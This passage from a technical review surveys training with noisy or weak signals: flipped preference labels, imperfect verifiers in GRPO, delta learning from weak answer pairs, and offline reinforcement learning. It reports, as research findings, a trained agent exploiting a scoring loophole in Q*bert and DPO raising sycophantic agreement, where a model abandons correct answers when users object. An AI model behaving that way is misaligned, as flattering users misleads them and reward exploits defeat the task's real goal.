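The proof that an upper limit is enough makes the strong assumption that one response is always truly better, so any disagreement among judges is an error. If a quarter of careful judges really prefer the other response and the trainers set the limit at 30 percent, the loss treats their judgments as errors and keeps increasing the model's preference for the majority's choice.

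Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on public dialogue and summarization data, using GPT-5 to judge each trained model's answers against the same model's answers before preference training. With 40 percent of the dialogue labels flipped, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 69.8 percent of comparisons after ordinary DPO, 84.4 percent with the 2024 correction and 85.6 percent with the new loss. With no added flips, the figures were 85.4, 88.0 and 90.8 percent, and the remaining gaps may reflect errors already in the data. But on summaries with 40 percent of labels flipped, the new loss won 77.2 percent, about level with the 2024 correction and behind another robust method, Dr. DPO, at 82.9 percent.

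Trainers can also estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives a pair no weight when its estimated rate is one half. When the rate is higher, the loss can train the model toward the response labeled "rejected".

### Why the sign of J matters

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how a verifier's random mistakes affect reinforcement learning with GRPO. The result depends on Youden's J, the share of right attempts the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. A verifier with 20 percent false positives and 30 percent false negatives accepts 70 percent of right attempts and 20 percent of wrong ones, so $J = 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that is more likely to accept a wrong attempt than a right one.

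Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a particular question badly. Let $T$ be the share of right attempts that the verifier marks right and $F$ the share of wrong attempts that it marks right, so that $J = T - F$. The average mark is then

$$q = (1-p)\,T + p\,F = T - Jp.$$

Right attempts score $T - q = Jp$ above this average, and wrong attempts score $q - F = J(1-p)$ below it, so the gap between them is $J$. GRPO divides the marks by their standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the gap in advantage is $J/\sigma$.

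The next step turns this gap into a change in the model. Write $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a score that rises as bad answers become more likely. A bad attempt with advantage $A$ changes $z$ in proportion to $A(1-p)$, and a good attempt changes it in proportion to $-Ap$. Bad attempts occur with probability $p$ and good ones with probability $1-p$, so the average change in $z$ is proportional to $-p(1-p)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With a learning rate $\eta$, the result is

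$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $p$ is between 0 and 1, every factor after the minus sign is positive except possibly $J$. The probability of a bad answer therefore falls if $J$ is positive, stays the same if $J$ is zero, and rises if $J$ is negative.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its "fate", since any positive J eventually leads to the same result as a perfect verifier. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. For the verifier with 20 percent false positives and 30 percent false negatives, that estimate is right when the model gets half its attempts wrong. But when only 1 percent of attempts are wrong, learning is about ten times slower by the formula than with a perfect verifier, because most of the "wrong" marks are false negatives. The last errors could take a very long time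 to remove.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and reversing the results of the unit tests at chosen rates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on the first try. After two passes through the training data, the averages over five runs were as follows.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved |
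|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results support the prediction about direction, including the collapse when J is only slightly below zero. They are weaker evidence that all positive values of J lead to the same final accuracy, because training ended while the scores were still far apart.

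At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula's predictions for late training, but the formula predicts the opposite there, that learning should finish faster when there are no false negatives. The formula does fit the result early in training, when about 87 percent of attempts are wrong. A verifier whose only errors are false negatives then gives very few positive marks, so $\sigma$ is small and each positive mark has a large effect. The gap in advantage is therefore more than twice as large as with false positives if groups are very large, and about a quarter larger in the groups of eight used here.

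The formula has other limits. If the model never produces a right answer, $p$ stays at 1, however good the verifier is. Many trainers add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J moves that point closer to the original model, so errors affect the final result. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the flip rates.

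Trainers who know the error rates can correct the marks, much as they can correct a preference loss. Subtracting $F$ from each mark and dividing by $J$ gives the right mark on average. This has no effect by itself in GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, so the correction has to come after that step. Gupta and Joshi report that one method of this kind gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own typical mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

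### How much random flipping models tolerate

Some models learn well from marks that are only slightly better than chance. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with four attempts at each. They reversed the marks of all four attempts on randomly chosen questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, the model started at about 5 percent and peaked at 75.85 percent with accurate marks. With marks reversed on 40 percent of the questions, a J of 0.2, it peaked at 72.02 percent. At 50 percent, where J is zero, training collapsed.

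Llama-3.1-8B tolerated wrong marks far less well than Qwen. Its accuracy fell to zero when the marks were flipped on 30 percent of the questions, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning ability, since Llama also did much worse than Qwen with accurate marks. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise finds that tolerance depends on how well a model's existing abilities fit the task.

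The formula for J cannot explain the collapse. It was derived for GRPO, whereas Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm. The larger problem may be that the formula describes only the model's average movement. Real training also has random scatter around that average, and the scatter grows relative to the signal as J falls. A model that seldom finds the right answer has few good attempts to learn from, so the scatter could push it off course before the average movement has any effect.

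Qwen's results may also overstate how much these models learn from the rewards, since some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept improving on new problems when nearly every answer in the answer key was the model's own most common wrong answer, while Llama models tended to overfit to the wrong answers.

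Lv and colleagues found that training is less robust to the errors of a learned reward model, which are not purely random. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests using reward models of different accuracy. The reward model with 75 percent accuracy worked almost as well as the one with 85 percent. At 65 percent, the trained model did much worse, losing to the one trained at 85 percent by a net 25 percent of comparisons. The weakest reward model's scores also clustered near the middle, so its error rate may not be the only cause.

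The way errors are grouped matters too. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, April 2026) compared four patterns of random error on short Python problems, each with three unit tests. The patterns flipped single test results, all the results of one attempt, one test's results for every attempt in a group, or all the results in a group, each at a rate of 10 percent. Flipping results for a whole group lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points in the two models tested, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Flipping single results or single attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

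Simple right-or-wrong marks show why this could happen. Flipping every mark in a group reverses the sign of each attempt's advantage but leaves its size unchanged. With a flip rate of $e$, the average advantage is therefore $1-2e$ times the correct one, or 80 percent of it at a 10 percent flip rate. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, their marks are still equal after flipping, so the model learns nothing from them.

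Suppose that all eight attempts are wrong and the verifier marks one of them right. That attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the model learns to repeat a wrong answer. If each verdict has an independent 10 percent chance of being flipped, 57 percent of all-wrong groups contain at least one such mistake. These mistakes fall on different wrong answers and may cancel over many groups, but they add a lot of scatter. Lv and colleagues wrote, without testing it, that flips of single outputs would only slow learning and barely affect the final result. Experiments by Plesner and colleagues suggest that these flips are the more harmful of the two patterns.

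Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate at which they flipped whole groups. Qwen3 8B stayed within about 1 point of the clean result up to 20 percent flips and within about 2 points at 30 percent, then dropped substantially at 40 percent. The test set had only 90 problems, so the true losses could be larger, even at the low rates. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the required code format, because the penalty for breaking it was never flipped. The researchers also drew new flips each time a problem came up, so a problem marked wrongly on one pass was usually marked correctly on the next, whereas a permanently faulty unit test would repeat its mistake on every pass.

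## The view that the gap between better and worse examples carries the lesson

When random errors cancel out, a model recovers the clean version of its data, so it will still be mediocre if that version is mediocre. Some researchers in robotics and preference learning make the stronger claim that a model can do better than every example in its data if the trainers mark which examples are worse. Comparing two poor answers can then show what makes one better than the other, and the model may improve in that respect beyond either answer.

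### Ranked demonstrations

An early version of this idea came from robotics. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, built on a method called T-REX, which learns from poor demonstrations that somebody has ranked. T-REX trains a neural network $\hat R$ to give each state a reward, so that better demonstrations earn a higher total. If demonstration $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the loss is

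$$-\log \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} \hat R(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} \hat R(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} \hat R(s)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a demonstration's total reward in place of $r$. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the behavior that maximizes this reward, and that behavior may be much better than the best demonstration.

Ranking demonstrations takes human effort, and some are too similar to rank. The 2019 method, D-REX, avoids this by producing its own worse demonstrations:

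1. Train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to imitate a mediocre demonstrator.
2. Run the policy with added noise, so that at each step it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$. Repeat this at several noise levels, from almost none to fully random.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, with less noise ranked higher.
4. Fit a reward function to the ranking with T-REX.
5. Use reinforcement learning to find the behavior that maximizes this reward.

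Random behavior by itself carries no information about the task, but it is useful as a comparison. Suppose a mediocre driver stays in lane 80 percent of the time, a car with random steering does so 10 percent of the time, and the radio is on half the time in both cases. Runs with less random steering spend more time in lane, so the learned reward function rewards staying in lane. Radio use doesn't change with the amount of random steering, so it gets no reward. A policy that maximizes this reward will stay in lane all the time, which no demonstration did.

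The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes performance worse. It can also reward the demonstrator's bad habits. If the driver always hugs the left edge of the lane, noise disrupts that habit too, so the reward function may count the habit as part of good driving.

Brown and colleagues also showed why a ranking can be more informative than good demonstrations alone. A reward function inferred from an expert's behavior can make the expert look best while giving the same value to a slightly flawed run and a disastrous one. Ranking the two runs rules out such a function. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they proved that random comparisons shrink the set of possible reward functions exponentially, and by their formula seven comparisons remove 99 percent of it. D-REX produces its comparisons by adding noise, so they are not random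 in this sense, and it probably needs many more.

The tests of D-REX covered two simulated robots and seven Atari games, and it outperformed the best demonstration on eight of these nine tasks. In Breakout, it scored 95 points, compared with 59 for the best demonstration. These results come from the best of three training runs. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. It scored 22,544 on Q*bert, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

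Both methods fit a reward function and then run reinforcement learning on it. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues removed these two stages in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023). They assumed that people compare two segments of behavior by how good the decisions were, rather than by how much reward each segment collected. A robot that moves steadily toward a cup but hasn't reached it yet may have earned no reward, but people would still prefer it to one that moves away. If the best policy is the one that maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, the quality of an action (relative to that policy's average) equals a constant $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability of taking it. The policy can therefore replace the reward function in the loss:

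$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+)}{\exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) + \exp \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)}\right].$$

The plus signs mark the preferred segment, the minus signs mark the other one, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The loss falls when the policy makes the actions in the preferred segment more probable relative to those in the other. The loss resembles DPO, extended to tasks with many steps.

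### Learning from two weak answers

In July 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed that preference training can improve a language model beyond the quality of the better answer in each pair, even when imitating that answer would make the model worse. They called this the delta learning hypothesis, with "delta" meaning the quality gap between the two answers.

Their first controlled test used an artificial goal, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 5.9 headings on average before training.

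| Training | Headings in the imitated or chosen answer | Headings in the rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, but training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised that number almost fourteenfold. Reversing the pairs nearly eliminated headings, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the gap within each pair must have caused the change. Imitation was less exact than the mixture formula predicts, since a model trained to imitate answers with nine headings wrote almost 25.

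The hypothesis grew out of an earlier pilot study of general answer quality. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it on the same pairs with DPO raised the score to 64.5.

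In another test, the chosen answers were the 8B model's own and the rejected ones came from the 3B model, so no chosen answer could be better than what the 8B model already produced. Training on these pairs still raised the 8B model's score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2.

In their largest experiment, Geng and colleagues built a replacement for the preference data used to train Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time. The original data had 271,000 prompts with answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and judging the answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B for every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for every rejected one, with no judge. Training on the new data raised the starting model's average score on 11 benchmarks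 from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.5 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 45.8.

Although the 3B model was weak on average, it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the starting model's 31.2, so some of the improvement in mathematics may have come from better answers rather than from the gap. Pairs from two Llama models give cleaner evidence because the better Llama model scored 75.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, slightly below the starting model's 76.0. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

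Labeling pairs by model size also introduced errors. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5 percent of the Qwen pairs, but relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o's choices left the average about the same, at 62.9. Preference training thus seems to tolerate a fair number of reversed pairs, as the theory of random errors predicts.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in models that reason step by step (*Decomposing the Delta*, 2026). They trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model paired with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. Nemotron improved about as much as it did with much stronger solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1 and checked for correctness. Training it only to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse.

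Another experiment by Lee and colleagues makes it less clear what the model learned. They built four sets of pairs from one model's solutions, covering every combination of right and wrong answers. All four improved Nemotron's mathematics score from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent, even the set where the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They concluded that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But wrong answers should usually come with worse reasoning, so some of the gain may come from DPO training on such text regardless of which answer is preferred.

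### Weak rejected answers in released models

Developers have deliberately used weak rejected answers to train at least one released family of models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further training to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. Its developers kept the Qwen3 32B responses as the chosen ones and paired them with much worse responses, explicitly following delta learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the 260,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter chat version matched responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. A GPT judge helped select most of the other pairs.

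The recipe relies on only half of the hypothesis. The rejected answers were deliberately weak, but the chosen answers came from a model much larger than the model being trained.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model whose developers reused the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs. Their first attempt at DPO made the model less accurate. Instella-MoE sends each word through only some of its components, and a balancing mechanism spreads the work among them. The developers had tuned this mechanism for earlier stages with higher learning rates. After they switched it off during DPO, the pairs improved the model's answers without damaging its reasoning.

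### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved that delta learning works in logistic regression, a simple method for sorting cases into two classes. Each model is a high-dimensional vector, and $\theta^*$ is the vector of a perfect classifier. A model's alignment $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. Its accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, which rises from 50% at $\alpha = 0$ to 100% at $\alpha = 1$.

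Two teachers label the same random cases. The student learns to make the better teacher's label more probable and the weaker teacher's label less probable. When the teachers agree, these two changes cancel, so the student learns only from cases on which they disagree. On average it moves in the direction $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and weaker teachers' vectors, scaled to length 1. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. Because one teacher is better than the other, this is positive even when both are bad.

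The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors, which can outweigh the useful part. For a student $\theta_0$ of length 1 and alignment $\alpha_0$, a small step along $v$ changes the alignment at the rate

$$\langle v, \theta^*\rangle - \alpha_0 \langle v, \theta_0\rangle.$$

The first term is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. The product $\langle v, \theta_0\rangle$ equals $\alpha_0(\alpha_c - \alpha_r) + n$, where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. Putting these together gives the condition in the theorem:

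$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 n > 0.$$

Suppose the teachers have alignments of 0.3 and 0.1 and the student has 0.6. Their accuracies are about 60, 53 and 70 percent, so both teachers are worse than the student. If all their errors are unrelated, $n = 0$ and

$$\kappa = (0.3 - 0.1)(1 - 0.6^2) = 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.128.$$

The result is positive, so the student improves at first, but in this example only very little. Its alignment peaks at about 0.607 when it has moved 0.11 times $v$, which raises its accuracy by roughly 0.3 percentage points. Beyond about 0.23 times $v$, it is worse than at the start because the teachers' errors build up faster than the useful part. With unlimited training, its alignment would approach 0.14, less than half that of the better teacher. Geng and colleagues therefore describe a "sweet spot" in the length of training.

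The assumption of unrelated errors also matters. It is reasonable for randomly chosen teachers, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90 percent of random teacher pairs help in more than 2,000 dimensions. But real language models learn from overlapping text and probably share many errors. In the example above, a correlation of 0.28 between the better teacher's errors and the student's would be enough to make $\kappa$ negative if the weaker teacher's errors were still unrelated to both.

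### Going too far along the gap

The model that wrote 81 headings had turned almost every word into a heading. Its training pairs showed that three headings were better than two, but not when to stop adding them. If the trainers wanted somewhat more structure, the training moved the model far past that.

Part of the reason lies in the DPO loss. Suppose trainers draw the chosen responses from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data prefer $a$ to $b$ with odds of $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. A model that fits the data perfectly has to match these odds. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that its output is then

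$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Trainers often set $\beta$ to 0.1 or less, which raises the ratio to the tenth power or higher. Suppose responses differ only in whether they contain a bulleted list, and lists appear in 60 percent of chosen responses and 50 percent of rejected ones. The ratio is 1.2 for responses with a list and 0.8 for the others, so $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of a list by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that used lists in 10 percent of its answers would then use them in about 86 percent, well above the rate in the chosen responses. Trainers usually stop before the model fits the data this closely.

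The formula cannot explain the 81 headings by itself, because no training answer had that many. Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it never appears in the data. That can hold only if the model adjusts each response separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for many responses, so training it to prefer three headings to two can also make it favor eighty.

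A further danger is that the chosen and rejected answers differ in ways the trainers never considered. Blank and colleagues studied one such trait in Olmo 3, sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The 7B chat model did this in 12 percent of test conversations before DPO and 32 percent after. When DPO used only the pairs that set Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B, the rate was 35 percent. Reversing those pairs lowered it to 0.6 percent.

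The pairs contained almost no examples of this behavior. Only 4 percent of the full data set was multi-turn conversations, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. Chosen answers also agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones. But Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B in tests. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on answers from other pairs of teachers, and the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the resulting models. Imitating the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

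Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behavior, but sycophancy hardly changed. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole data set. Reducing the difference in sycophancy between the two sources is probably more effective than looking for bad examples.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe the general problem. If a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share $p_c$ of one model's answers and a share $p_r$ of the other's, a classifier that looks only at that feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

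$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

With shares of 80 and 30 percent, the accuracy is 75 percent. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure, so the error is systematic. The clues were strong in real pairs. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82 percent of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B. For one pair of models, a classifier told the two apart perfectly using only formatting features of their mathematics answers.

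Their results are much less favorable to delta learning than those of Geng and colleagues. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, which came from many models and an AI judge, its average score rose by 4.80 points. When a single pair of models rewrote the answers, the score fell by an average of 0.14 points across the pairs tested. Using answers from nine models without a judge worked better than using a single pair for three of the four models they trained this way, though still worse than using the judged data. They did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that these caused the failure is indirect. The two studies used different generators, starting models and benchmarks, so the disagreement between them remains unexplained.

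### The size of the gap and the quality of the chosen answer

Geng and colleagues measured the effect of gap size by building 21 data sets, one for each possible pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap in ratings until it reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The gap between the 3B and 1.5B models was already past that level, which may be why data from two such small models could match the original Tülu 3 data.

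Two of the 21 data sets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from another strong model, with 32B or 14B parameters. During this training the model became less likely to produce either the chosen or the rejected answers, a problem that Razin and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement.

DPO allows this because its loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one. Suppose training makes the chosen response half as probable as before and the rejected response a hundred times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.52, although the model is now less likely to give the chosen response. The probability taken from both goes to other responses, and the loss does not control which ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most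 harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good behavior.

In these experiments, the quality of the chosen answer mattered up to a point. Pairs with chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the model being trained, helped less than the gap between their two answers would predict. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the model's own, better ones added little. Imitation, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and its benefit kept growing with their quality.

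Pan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same starting model. They used a reward model to score answers, then varied the quality of the chosen answer and the size of the gap separately. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap similar raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

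The two sets of results may be compatible. If all of Pan's gaps were already large enough, widening them would add little, as Geng and colleagues also found for gaps beyond 0.55 points. Some of Pan's low-quality chosen answers may also have been worse than the model's own, and in that range Geng and colleagues still saw a benefit from better chosen answers. The studies measured quality on different scales, so their published figures are not enough to confirm either explanation.

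A size difference doesn't guarantee a useful gap either. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) describes pairs of answers from two models in a family trained to answer questions by searching, where the 7B model's answer is preferred to the 3B model's. Training Qwen3-8B on these pairs lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. The paper suggests that the larger model was not simply a better version of the smaller one, because the two had practiced on tasks of different difficulty and learned different skills.

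### Which rejected answers teach the most

Trainers can also choose how wrong a rejected answer should be. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied this with school science questions. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on wrong answers. To answer a test question, they scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus its log-likelihood under the second, and picked the option with the highest score.

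The original model answered 60 percent of the test questions correctly, and the copy trained on correct answers reached 66 percent. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised accuracy to 81 percent. Most of the improvement came from doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points.

The kind of wrong answer made a large difference, and near-misses helped most. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the correct answer is table salt. A near-miss is salt water, which is another option for the same question. An irrelevant answer is "reduce the energy requirements", taken from another science question, and an unrelated one is "is playing the piano", taken from a different test. Even the unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70 percent, more than training on correct answers alone did.

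Hamdan and Yuret's measurements suggest why. Training on correct answers made irrelevant text less likely but left plausible wrong answers almost as likely as before, so the model still confused them with correct ones. Only the copy trained on near-misses sharply distinguished the two.

The measured benefit of near-misses may be too high, because the test's wrong options came from the same source as the near-misses in training. The second copy could have learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help on this test but not elsewhere. The method also only chooses between given answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would write better answers.

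Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near-misses in models that write full solutions. They trained a separate model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning, by rewarding it for a wrong final answer, the correct format and a high score from a reward model. They used DPO to train target models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, with the separate model's solutions as the rejected responses and the target model's own correct solutions as the chosen ones.

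For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on seven benchmarks was 39.43 after reinforcement learning alone and 39.89 after further training with the convincing wrong solutions as the rejected responses. It fell to 38.86 when the rejected responses were ordinary wrong solutions. The order was the same for the other two models. The convincing solutions produced small gains over reinforcement learning alone, between 0.24 and 0.55 points. (The abstract's figure of 2.03 points matches a comparison with a model that had imitated wrong reasoning.) The stronger evidence is that ordinary wrong solutions lowered the average for all three models, by almost 4 points in one case.

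These results seem to conflict with the finding that larger gaps help, since a near-miss looks closer to the right answer than nonsense does. One explanation is that how the two answers differ matters as well as how much. A near-miss has the same subject and layout as the correct answer, so the two differ mostly in correctness. An answer from a much weaker model may also differ in length, formatting and how much it agrees with the user, and DPO can amplify any of these differences. For the disease question, a useful pair would be two explanations of similar length and style, one ending in "9 percent" and the other in the clinicians' mistaken "90 percent".

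## The view that poor behavior is informative when its outcomes are recorded

Preference pairs depend on somebody's judgment that one response is better than another. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning often don't need such comparisons, because their data record what each action led to. A model can learn from these outcomes when the person who produced the data never did the task well, or even acted at random.

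### What a random walk shows

Suppose a robot moves through a maze of four rooms by picking doors at random. Room A has doors to B and C. B's only door leads back to A. C has doors to A and D, and D has doors to C and the exit. A computer logs each step as a room, a door, a reward and the next room. The reward is 1 for leaving the maze and 0 for every other step.

A model that imitates this robot will also wander at random. But the log records where each door leads, so we can use the formula for $Q(s,a)$ from the first section to find a route. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the exit door in D is worth 1, the door from C to D is worth 0.9, and the door from A to C is worth 0.81. The door from A to B is worth only about 0.66, because the robot has to return to A before it can head for the exit. Taking the most valuable door in each room gives the shortest way out, even if the robot never walked that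 route from start to finish.

The same calculation can join parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recording goes from A to C and then back to the dead end, while another starts in C and reaches the exit. Neither shows a complete route from A to the exit. A filter that kept only the successful recording would discard the step from A to C. Kumar and colleagues cite navigation as a task where failed attempts may contain pieces of a successful one.

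Stitching works only if the recorded state includes everything that affects the outcome. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked healthier, and the records don't mention how the patients looked, the drug will seem more effective than it is. More records of the same kind will not correct the error.

Some roboticists use failures only to teach models what actions lead to. *WorldLine* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after a given action. Its developers added recordings of missed grasps, slipping objects and collisions to the training data without labeling them as failures. Labels are unnecessary because the simulator only has to predict what happens next, whether or not the outcome is desirable.

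### Pessimism about untried actions

The log of the maze covered every door, but most real records leave out many actions. The formula for $Q$ takes a maximum over all actions, so the model has to estimate the values of untried ones, and the maximum favors estimates that are too high. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the estimates err at random with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. The formula then passes this error back to earlier steps. Trying the action would soon reveal the mistake, but offline learning allows no new trials.

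Many offline methods therefore use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the data seldom include. In the version that Kumar and colleagues analyze, each update subtracts a penalty $b(s,a)$:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a').$$

The hats mark estimates from the data, and $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. With plenty of data, the penalty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times action $a$ was taken in state $s$ in the data.

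If the penalty is simplified to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of patients, a treatment with an average reward of 0.8 over 4 patients gets a penalty of 0.5 and a score of 0.3. A treatment with an average of 0.6 over 100 patients gets a penalty of 0.1 and a score of 0.5, so the pessimistic method chooses it. Other offline methods have a similar effect by keeping the new policy close to the behavior in the data.

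Pessimism prevents serious mistakes, but it cannot replace missing experience. A random walk soon covers a small maze. But if a task requires ten correct choices in a row from four options each, and any mistake ends the attempt, only about one random attempt in a million will succeed. Random behavior therefore provides much less information about the later stages of a long task, because it rarely reaches them.

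### Bounds for imitation and offline learning

Kumar and colleagues derived upper bounds on the shortfall of each method, meaning how much less reward it earns on average than the best possible policy. They assumed that no attempt can earn more than 1 in total, as in a task that a robot either completes or fails. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for imitation is

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N},$$

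and the bound for pessimistic offline learning is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $N$ is the number of recorded steps.
- $|S|$ is the number of possible states.
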